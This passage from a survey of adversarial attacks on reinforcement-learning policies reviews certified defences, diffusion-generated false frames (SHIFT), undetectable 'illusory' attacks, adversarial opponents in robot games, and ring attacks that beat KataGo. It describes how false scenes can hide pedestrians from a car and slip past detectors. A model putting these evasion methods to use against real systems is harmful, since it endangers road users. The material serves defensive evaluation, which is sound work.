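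*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training policies to improve their certificates. The certified budget for a whole episode comes from a numerical search, which gradient training can't use directly, so the method trains the policy to increase an estimate of the certified radius at each step. To keep training stable, the policy also imitates the actions of a second network that learns the task in the ordinary way. The certified average return was up to twice that of policies trained only with noise.

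Another approach is to train a policy to avoid bad episodes. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang extend ReCePS from the average return to a measure that penalises variation:

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β below 0

Here R is the return and E is the average over episodes. For β near 0, U is close to the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. If a policy earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average return is 0.9, but its risk-averse value U at β = −0.6 is 0.87. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same β can mean mild caution in one task and extreme caution in another.

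They trained policies with different values of β and certified each one for both average return and the risk-averse measure. On Lunar Lander, the certified average return rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem showed the same rise and fall. Risk-averse training helped most at large budgets.

The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out over ten levels, and repairing it costs 2 before it fails and 5 after. The best policy repairs the machine once wear reaches a threshold, and a risk-averse policy uses a lower threshold. An attacker who makes a badly worn machine look slightly newer is then less likely to prevent the repair. If the policy is too cautious, it makes so many early repairs that their cost lowers even its guaranteed return.

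The rise and fall appears in all three tasks, but each curve comes from a single trained policy per setting, so the drop at −0.8 could partly reflect variation between training runs. The large budgets need care as well. The experiments used noise of 0.05 on Lunar Lander and 0.2 on CartPole, with budgets up to 1. The policy-smoothing formula gives the following guarantees for a return that 95% of noisy episodes reach, ignoring sampling error:

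| Budget B | Lunar Lander, σ = 0.05 | CartPole, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 36% |

On Lunar Lander, the guaranteed return is barely above the lowest possible value once the budget exceeds 0.2. When a bound has fallen to the level of the worst episodes, it will be higher for a policy whose worst episodes are less bad, even if tampering changes that policy's actions just as easily. This may explain part of the gain from risk aversion at large budgets.

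The derivation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this by noting that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but that alone doesn't rule out a more harmful attack spread over many steps. The merging argument of Kumar and colleagues does rule it out for L2 budgets, and also for L1 budgets, which are stricter. Li, Panda and Xiang describe their work as the first effort to improve certificates as well as compute them, although CAMP had done so in January 2025.

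### Where the guarantee stops

A smoothing certificate applies only to the policy with its noise. If the noise is removed after certification to get a better clean return, the certificate no longer applies. A fair comparison with an undefended policy should therefore include the clean return of the noisy policy.

The sampled episodes also have to come from the task the policy will perform in use. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee covers only attacks in that simulator. Ten thousand episodes of CartPole take about half an hour, but 10,000 journeys in a real car would be a major undertaking. On a real road, other drivers or worn brakes could lower the success rate even without an attack. The 95% or 99% confidence level accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for differences between the simulator and the road.

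Attacks can't yet show how much of the gap between the certified bound and the measured return is due to a loose bound. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed policies, the return stayed well above the certified bound, but they couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. Their attack chose perturbations by averaging the network's ratings over 128 noise samples, while the policy acted on a single noise draw that the attacker couldn't predict.

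Changes outside the stated set can be small in everyday terms. Suppose a pedestrian covers 200 pixels of a frame, and erasing the figure changes each pixel's brightness by 0.3. That change has an L2 size of 4.2, about 21 times a budget of 0.2, and the attacker must repeat it in every frame where the pedestrian would be visible. A certificate for B = 0.2 remains true after such an attack, but it can't be used to tell whether the car will stop.

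## Tampering that changes what the observation says

Most of the attacks, defences and certificates described so far limit the attacker to small numerical changes. Someone who has taken over a camera feed isn't bound by that limit, and can show a self-driving car an empty road while a pedestrian stands on it. Experiments that ran both kinds of attack on the same policies suggest that good results against small perturbations often don't predict how a policy will cope with a false scene, and simple geometry partly explains why.

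### Why a norm ball rarely contains a different situation

The pedestrian at the end of the previous section covered 200 pixels, each differing from the road behind by 0.3 of the brightness range. With an L-infinity budget of 15/255, an attacker can move each pixel only a fifth of the way towards the road's brightness. The pedestrian's image fades slightly but stays in the same place, so a good image network can still detect it.

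*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* defines changed meaning exactly. An alteration changes a frame's meaning if, of all the frames the environment can produce, the one nearest to the altered frame in the L2 norm is not the true frame. When the attacker moves all 200 pixels by ε towards the road's grey level, the altered frame is √200 × ε from the true frame and √200 × (0.3 − ε) from a frame of the empty road. The empty road is nearer only when ε exceeds 0.15, or about 38 grey levels. Altering other pixels doesn't help the attacker, because it adds the same amount to both squared distances.

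To hide an object, an attacker needs a budget greater than half the contrast between the object and its background. At 15/255, the attacker can hide only things that differ from the background by less than 30 grey levels, such as a dark coat at dusk. The argument also depends on the observation being an image. If a policy reads a position from GPS, a reading that is off by one metre describes a different and plausible situation.

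The definition is broader than a safety tester needs, since it also counts a frame of the same road in slightly brighter light as a different frame. The important cases for safety are those in which the right action for the false frame differs from the right action for the true one.

A small perturbation can make a network act as if the situation were different. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), a white-box attacker with an L-infinity budget pushes a world model's internal state towards the state that a different scene would produce, and the system then plans from that state. The altered frame still depicts the true scene, so a better network could recover it. But if the attacker replaces a pedestrian with empty road, the frame no longer contains the information needed to recover the true scene.

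Smoothness penalties and certificates don't address tampering that changes what the observation shows. They make a policy choose the same action for every frame close to the true one. If an attacker replaces the true frame with a convincing picture of an empty road, a well-trained policy will reliably drive on, as it would for any frame similar to that picture.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested policies with simple image edits that need no access to the policy: a shift of one or two pixels, a rotation of a few degrees, median blur, a change of brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, and a slight change of perspective. Even a one-pixel shift usually lies far outside a ball of radius 15/255, because it changes the pixels along every sharp edge by the full contrast.

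Korkmaz measured the impact of each edit as

impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

so that 0 means no harm and 1 means complete collapse. On five Atari games, the edits did about as much damage to ordinary DQN policies as a gradient attack that minimised the size of its perturbation. On JamesBond they did more, with an impact of 0.87 for shifting and 0.45 for the gradient attack.

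The next test compared ordinary policies with two kinds trained to resist small perturbations, SA-DQN and RADIAL:

| Edit | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
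| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In an earlier study, one defended policy on BankHeist lost almost nothing to five attacks limited to changes of one grey level. In this study, a shift of one pixel in each direction ruined both kinds of defended policy. The defences carried over to this kind of tampering in one clear case, where blur hardly affected SA-DQN on BankHeist.

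Korkmaz goes further and concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies than these defences do. The table can't support that, because most of the edits were strong enough to ruin every policy. Varying the strength of the edits gives better evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made a defended policy collapse but barely affected an ordinary one. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as the other settings suggest, the smallest change is only about three grey levels. A defended policy can therefore fail just outside the budget it trained for, even when the scene hasn't changed.

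None of Korkmaz's edits changes the state of the game, since a shifted Pong screen still shows the ball in the same place relative to the paddles. The policy fails because the picture is unfamiliar, and a defender can fix that. Sun, Liu and colleagues, who developed the SHIFT attack, repeated some of the edits on Pong. Under a one-pixel shift, an SA-DQN policy scored −21, the minimum, while a policy with the diffusion-based denoiser DMBP scored 17.8. After they also trained the denoiser on rotated and shifted frames, the policy using it scored 18.8 under a larger shift and 20 under a three-degree rotation. The edits were fixed in advance, so an attacker who chose a new rotation at each step might do more damage.

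### False episodes that obey the physics

A system that checks its observations over time could catch many attacks, because perturbed readings tend to break the laws of motion. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed an attacker who avoids this. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the observations and actions in an episode without an attack, and let ρ_ν be the distribution under attacker ν. The attacker minimises the return subject to

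KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

where ε now limits how detectable the attack is. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a perfect illusion, and no test of the observations and actions can beat a random guess about whether an attacker is present.

Their example has one step and two possible states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The policy should take a different action in each, and its expected return without an attack is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the return to 0, but the policy then observes the first state in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3, which makes the attack detectable. An attacker using a perfect illusion misreports the first state every time and the second state half the time. The policy then observes the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6, so the attacker does slightly less damage when avoiding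 detection.

A policy designed for this attack could recover much of the loss. Suppose the right action earns 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and a wrong action earns nothing. These rewards reproduce the returns above. A policy that reverses its responses would earn 5/6 under the perfect illusion, but it would earn 0 without an attack, and the observations do not distinguish the two cases.

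For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusions by mirroring the starting state. For example, if the real pole leans 2 degrees left, the policy observes one leaning 2 degrees right. A simulator then computes every later observation from the false start and the policy's actual actions, so the policy observes a consistent episode while the real pole falls over. They also trained attackers with a small positive limit on detectability. The table compares both kinds of attack with an ordinary trained attacker by average return and the share of episodes that an automatic detector flagged.

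| Task | No attack | Ordinary trained attacker | Attacker with limited detectability | Perfect illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The detector also flagged about 3% of episodes without an attack, so it was useless against the illusions. The ordinary attacker usually did more damage, but an alarm might have stopped it. Perfect illusions generally succeeded, but in Hopper the policy kept 71% of its return.

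Ten graduate students also watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They judged that the system was different in 81% of the videos with the ordinary attacker, 32% of those with the limited attacker and 34% of those without an attack. This is weak evidence that nobody could learn to spot the limited attacker, because the study had so few people and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

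These attacks need a good simulator, and they were tested on observations of at most 17 numbers. Producing a consistent false video is much harder.

### How SHIFT produces a false frame

SHIFT uses a diffusion model to produce such frames. It works in two stages:

1. Before the attack, the attacker trains the diffusion model on ordinary episodes to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. In a tenth of the training examples, the attacker leaves out this history, so the model also learns what frames look like in general.
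2. During the attack, the model starts with random noise and turns it into a frame in five steps. At each step, it predicts the noise to remove as Γ × (prediction with the history) + (1 − Γ) × (prediction without it). A larger Γ ties the frame more closely to the history.
3. At each of these steps, the attacker also changes the unfinished frame to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action that the policy takes on the false frame ŝ. The critic-based attack has the same aim.
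4. A further correction keeps the frame realistic. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on genuine frames rebuilds strange ones badly, so the attacker changes the frame to reduce the rebuilding error.

The attacker needs a new diffusion model for each environment but can use it against any policy in that environment. Only the third item depends on the policy.

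SHIFT-O gives the model the true history, so the false frame stays close to the true scene but might omit part of it. In a driving simulator, it erased the people and bicycles at a crossing. SHIFT-I gives the model the false history that the policy has observed, so the frames continue an imaginary episode. In the same simulator, it showed the view from a car that had already passed the crossing.

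### Three properties that no attack yet fully combines

Sun, Liu and colleagues compare attacks by whether the false frame changes the observation's meaning, fits the history the policy has observed, and stays close to the true trajectory. They count a false frame as fitting the history if the genuine frame nearest to it has a nonzero probability of coming next, given the policy's recent observations. They count it as close to the true trajectory if the L2 distances between the observed and true frames over the last k steps add up to less than a chosen threshold.

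| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits the observed history | Stays close to the true trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm-bounded perturbation | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly, because objects can vanish abruptly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

Sun, Liu and colleagues call this a fundamental trilemma, but it describes existing attacks and doesn't prove that the properties conflict. They leave finding a better combination as an open problem. An attacker could satisfy all three properties by erasing a pedestrian from every frame, starting with the first one that would have shown the pedestrian. The road would stay clear from one frame to the next, and only the pedestrian's pixels would differ from the truth. Other clues could still reveal the attack, such as a car ahead braking for no visible reason.

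### What SHIFT did to defended policies

The clearest comparison with norm-bounded attacks uses a single policy for Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The policy uses the DP-DQN defence, which combines a diffusion model with cautious decisions. In the PA-AD attack, a trained director chooses the harmful actions.

| Attack | Return | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
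| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

An undefended policy scores 34.1 without an attack. The results don't include DP-DQN's score without an attack, so the size of its loss is uncertain, but it is at least 19.4 points, the drop from 30.0 to 10.6. A budget 15 times as large lowered the policy's score by one point, while the false episodes lowered it by almost 20. The rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered the score less, because SHIFT-O searches for harmful actions.

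However, the norm-bounded attacks may have been weak. Projected gradient descent changed slightly fewer actions at the larger budget, even though every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget was also allowed at the larger one. A poor search could therefore explain part of the gap between the two kinds of attack.

The same gap appears with other policies. On Pong, a PPO policy with the DMBP denoiser scored 20.8 out of 21 under projected gradient descent at one grey level and −20.0 under SHIFT-I. On Highway, a policy with DMBP earned 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under the maximal action difference attack and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

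The next table shows average returns over ten runs when SHIFT attacked at every step. Each cell gives the return under SHIFT-O, then under SHIFT-I. AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Policy | Freeway | Pong | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 34.1 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| Undefended | 1.2 / 12.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 / 19.4 | −21.0 / −20.8 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 / 20.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
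| CAR-DQN | 10.2 / 15.0 | −20.8 / −21.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 / 10.6 | −20.6 / −21.0 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 / 19.2 | −14.0 / −20.6 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Training against small perturbations helped on Freeway, made no difference on Pong and was associated with lower returns on AirSim. On BankHeist, where the undefended policy earns 680 without an attack, no policy earned more than 20 under attack.

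The table does not reliably show which defence is best. SHIFT has a setting for how strongly it steers each frame towards a harmful action. On Freeway, this was 6 against the undefended policy and the two diffusion-based defences but 4.5 against the other three defences, so those three may have faced a weaker attack. Several defended Freeway policies also scored close to 20, which might be what a policy earns by always moving the chicken forward, regardless of traffic. A tester could check by measuring that policy's return.

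### Evidence that SHIFT is less damaging than it looks

When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, it did little harm to most policies in Doom, a first-person shooting game. The undefended policy scored 75.4 without an attack. Under this attack, five of the six policies scored between 55 and 65. The sixth, WocaR-DQN, averaged −38 with a standard deviation of 202, so some of its runs must have scored far lower than others. On Freeway, DMBP still scored 31.0 under the same attack.

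The label "a quarter of the steps" is misleading for SHIFT-I, which seems far more damaging at that setting and lowers DP-DQN's score in Doom to −252. The quarter counts only the frames that SHIFT-I steers towards a harmful action. The attacker also replaces all the other frames with generated ones to maintain the imaginary episode.

Some results also suggest that SHIFT could do more harm than the main figures show. On Freeway, SHIFT-I lowered DP-DQN's score to 10.6 when it steered every frame and to 7.4 when it steered a quarter of them. An attacker who can steer every frame can also steer fewer, so 7.4 is the better estimate of the worst case.

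The attacker in these tests has access to the true state at every step, the policy, the defence and a clean copy of the environment. Generating a frame takes about 0.2 seconds on a powerful graphics card, compared with 0.02 seconds for a ten-step gradient attack. That allows about five frames per second, fewer than an ordinary video camera records, though Sun, Liu and colleagues consider it fast enough for real time. The frames were greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, in which a distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels. Producing a convincing full-resolution video would be harder.

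### Measuring realism and similarity

Since a norm can't describe these attacks, researchers need other measures of how well a false frame would pass inspection. Sun, Liu and colleagues use four:

- Reconstruction error is the L2 distance between a frame and the autoencoder's copy of it. A low value should mean that the frame looks genuine.
- Wasserstein distance is the cost of moving the brightness in one frame around until it matches the next. A low value means little visible change between them.
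- SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions in the false and true frames. Identical frames score 1.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both frames to an image-recognition network and compares its internal activations. Identical frames score 0.

| Attack on Freeway | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein distance (× 1,000) | SSIM | LPIPS |
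|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 1/255 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

A SHIFT-O frame may show a car that isn't there, yet it scores closer to the true frame on SSIM and LPIPS than a frame with one grey level of noise does. Both measures average over the whole image, so a small object hardly affects them. A high similarity score is therefore no evidence that the meaning is unchanged.

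The reconstruction errors favour SHIFT unfairly, because the attack appears to refine its frames with the same autoencoder that is used to measure the errors. One grey level of noise barely alters a frame, so genuine frames probably also have errors near 3.45. If they do, a detector could flag frames with errors near 1 as unusually low.

The Wasserstein distance only roughly measures whether an observation fits the history. If a pedestrian vanishes between two frames, the distance is small because little brightness moves, even though a real pedestrian can't vanish. Two detectors based on this distance caught all the norm-bounded attacks at 15/255 but only one of the three at 1/255. They missed the rotation, the shift and both versions of the SHIFT attack.

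A third detector, DIRE, detects images made by diffusion models. It recognised over 95% of frames from an ordinary diffusion model but under 5% of SHIFT's. The developers had trained it only on ordinary diffusion frames, so training it on SHIFT's frames would more fairly test what a defender could achieve.

### When the false observation could be genuine

Better detectors and networks can't remove one limit. If an attacker shows a frame that could have come from a genuine empty road, a policy that reads only that frame must respond in the same way to both. The best it can do is choose the action with the highest average value over the states that could lie behind the frame:

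a = argmax over a of Σₛ P(s | o) Q(s, a)

P(s | o) is the probability that the true state is s when the policy observes o.

Suppose a pedestrian is on the road at 10% of crossings, and an attacker hides 20% of these pedestrians from the car. Out of 1,000 crossings, the car observes a clear road at 920, but a pedestrian is present at 20 of those, or 2.2%. If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for a stop, driving on after a clear observation has an average penalty of 2.2. The car should therefore stop at every crossing, even though 97.8% of its clear observations are correct.

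With these costs, stopping is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 1%, which happens when the attacker hides more than one pedestrian in eleven. Below that rate, the best policy drives on and hits every pedestrian the attacker hides. Above it, the car never moves, so the attacker has disabled it without causing a collision. No training method can do better with the same information. A designer also won't know the true rate, and a policy prepared for too high a rate will stop unnecessarily.

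### Independent sensors, history and trusted readings

Information that the attacker can't control changes the calculation. Suppose the car also has a radar that detects 95% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear roads. The table compares four cases over 1,000 crossings.

| Rule | Stops | Collisions | Average cost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the camera | 80 | 20 | 2.08 |
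| Always stop | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stop if the camera or the radar shows a pedestrian | 117 | 1 | 0.22 |
| The same rule, but the attacker also hides pedestrians from the radar | 98 | 20 | 2.10 |

The radar prevents 19 of the 20 collisions and lets the car drive most of the time. It helps only if the attacker can't deceive both sensors together, and Franzmeyer and colleagues cite work that attacks cameras and laser scanners at once. A second camera on the same compromised network adds little protection. Partly for this reason, Franzmeyer and colleagues call for defences in hardware and in the system as a whole, as well as better software.

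Checking observations against history helps when the false frames contradict earlier ones. In AirSim, the two defences that use history, DP-DQN and DMBP, scored 18.8 and 20.8 under SHIFT-O, about twice the undefended policy's score. Under SHIFT-I they scored 4.8 and 6.2, no better than the undefended policy, because the history they relied on was also false.

A trusted reading is an observation that the attacker can't alter, such as a frame from a separate protected camera. A single true frame can expose SHIFT-I if it arrives before the harm is done. If the system receives one at random with probability q at each step, an attack lasting n steps escapes every check with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 30-step attack, that is 21% when q is 5% and 4% when q is 10%. The timing of the trusted frames must be unpredictable, or the attacker can work around them. Against SHIFT-O, the system must also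 compare objects instead of whole frames, because the true and false frames may differ in only a few pixels. Even without a comparison, a true frame gives the policy a chance to brake.

No defence published since SHIFT appears to have reported success against it. *TCRL*, from 2026, still limits the attacker to a norm ball around the true state.

### How to test a policy with false scenes

In a simulator, a tester can create a realistic false scene without a diffusion model by leaving a pedestrian in the physics and removing the figure only from the images that the policy receives. The resulting frames are exactly those an empty road would produce, and generating them takes no more computation than an ordinary run. For a video game, the tester can run a second copy of the game from a different starting point and show the policy the frames from that copy.

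| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian from the first frame onwards | Whether any other sensor or clue makes the car stop |
| Remove a pedestrian who was visible a second ago | Whether the system uses its history |
| Show a consistent false episode from a second simulator | Whether trusted readings or other sensors expose it in time |
| Deceive two sensors at once | How much the defence depends on their independence |
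| Show genuine clear roads | How often the defence stops the car for nothing |

Deleting objects in this way tests the consequences of a false scene, not how easily an attacker could create one. It may also miss the most harmful scene, so testers should try deleting several objects at different moments, or train an attacker to choose the objects and moments.

When the system includes a detector, the score should depend on whether the alarm comes in time. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the attacker's gain to zero in every episode that the detector flagged. This scoring would give full credit for an alarm that sounds after the collision. For a car, the tester should count an alarm as a success only if it leaves enough distance to stop, and should report both the collision rate and the rate of unnecessary stops.

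## Opponents that create misleading observations by how they act

The attacks described so far all require access to the policy's inputs. Someone who shares a road with a self-driving car or plays a board game against a program has no such access but can choose how to behave. A pedestrian who walks oddly could make the car's network misjudge where they are going, so that the car acts badly even though every camera frame is accurate. Researchers call an opponent trained to have this effect an adversarial policy, and they call its target the victim.

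A norm budget can't measure the strength of this kind of attack. The opponent doesn't edit the observations, so the perturbation set B(s) contains only the true observation and ε is zero at every step. The certificates described earlier don't help either, because they assume that the other agents behave as they did in the sampled episodes.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies for four two-player games with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. The other two are sumo contests, one between two-legged Humanoids and one between four-legged Ants, in which the first robot to fall loses. Another team had trained the attacked policies for 680 to 1,360 million steps by self-play,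 in which a policy practises against earlier versions of its opponent.

The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its network parameters. Because the victim is frozen, training the attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as it is for attackers that edit observations, but here the attacker's actions are movements of its own body. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, with a reward only at the end of each game. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

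In You Shall Not Pass, the trained attacker won 86% of games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. The attacker never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Humanoid sumo, where falling loses the game, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

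A strange opponent is not enough to produce this result. Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in some Kick and Defend match-ups. To find out whether the attacker worked through the victim's observations, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value:

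| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Trained attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blind to its opponent | 78% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost completely protected it from the attacker. The attacker's body was just as much of an obstacle to the blind runner, so the attacker must have beaten the sighted runner through what that runner observed.

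The attack was much less effective in Ant sumo, where the victim observes 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions, than in Humanoid sumo, where it observes 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its observation. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the four-legged Ant is also harder to topple than the two-legged Humanoid.

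### A bystander who never touches the robot

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an opponent can mislead a policy by controlling only two numbers in its observations. Their simulated robot carries two boxes to a cart while a human walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot receives the exact positions of everything in the scene, and the human can influence it only through the two coordinates of where they stand. The highest possible return is 6, minus a small penalty for each step.

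Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, then trained three attackers against each robot to minimise its return. The robots achieved close to the maximum return with the random human, but an attacker could lower a robot's mean return by as much as 126%, making it negative. In a typical attack, the human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot froze on its way to the second box. Some attackers also worked on robots they had not been trained against, and one lowered such a robot's return more than the attackers trained against that robot did.

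The human's position has no bearing on the task, so the best policy would ignore it. The robots had not learned to ignore it, and a human taking random steps had rarely reached the places where they failed. When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who covered more of the map, mean returns stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 against every attacker. Lim and Soh don't make clear whether they trained new attackers for these robots. If they didn't, the result shows only that the old attacks stopped working.

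### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were clumsy compared with people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play. Its network proposes moves, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. Search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions examined per move.

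The attackers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters or compute gradients. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo would move next, it got the move from KataGo's network. Each attacker trained first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

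The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It tricked KataGo into passing, which let the game end while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But the rule also created a weakness, because KataGo could no longer pass in standoffs where the player who moves first loses stones.

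A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different flaw. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (with the passing rule) | 100% | 1,048 |
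| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already well above human level at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. More search helps KataGo defend itself, but it is impractical, and KataGo still loses most games.

The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players later repeated the strategy against several other leading programs.

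High average skill therefore did not predict robustness. KataGo's self-play training never taught it to judge these rings correctly, although in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In a later experiment with a different network, the program became vulnerable to the attacker early in training and grew more vulnerable as it became stronger.

### Three defences and newly trained attackers

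In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to later versions of KataGo and two new defences. The first defence alternated between training the program and training an attacker for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some researchers had suspected that convolution caused programs to misjudge large rings.

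The table compares attackers that predate each defence with attackers trained after it. Visits are for the defended program, and compute is a share of the compute used to train that program.

| Defence | Older attacker wins | New attacker wins | New attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of training on attack positions (December 2023) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
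| Nine rounds of alternating training | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

Against the older attackers, every defence looks almost completely successful. All the new attackers in the table used versions of the ring attack, varying the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A person who knows how to stop one version can stop them all, but the programs had learned to recognise particular versions. Another new attacker used a different trick, in which the December 2023 program gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

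The defences did make attacks harder, since the original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits. But the program from the nine rounds also played worse, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo version it started from. The transformer result is weaker evidence, because its attacker had used more compute than the transformer. However, 84% of that compute went into the original attacker, before the transformer was involved. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

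Pelrine also repeated attacks on KataGo's own defended versions. One succeeded on his third attempt at 4,096 visits, while another took over 20 attempts at 512 visits. He could carry out the two-stone trick only when the program didn't search.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution and transformer layers against the ring attacker. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. These positions came from an existing attack, so a newly trained attacker might be more effective. Tseng and colleagues' results cover KataGo only up to May 2024 and exclude the larger network that its developers began releasing that month.

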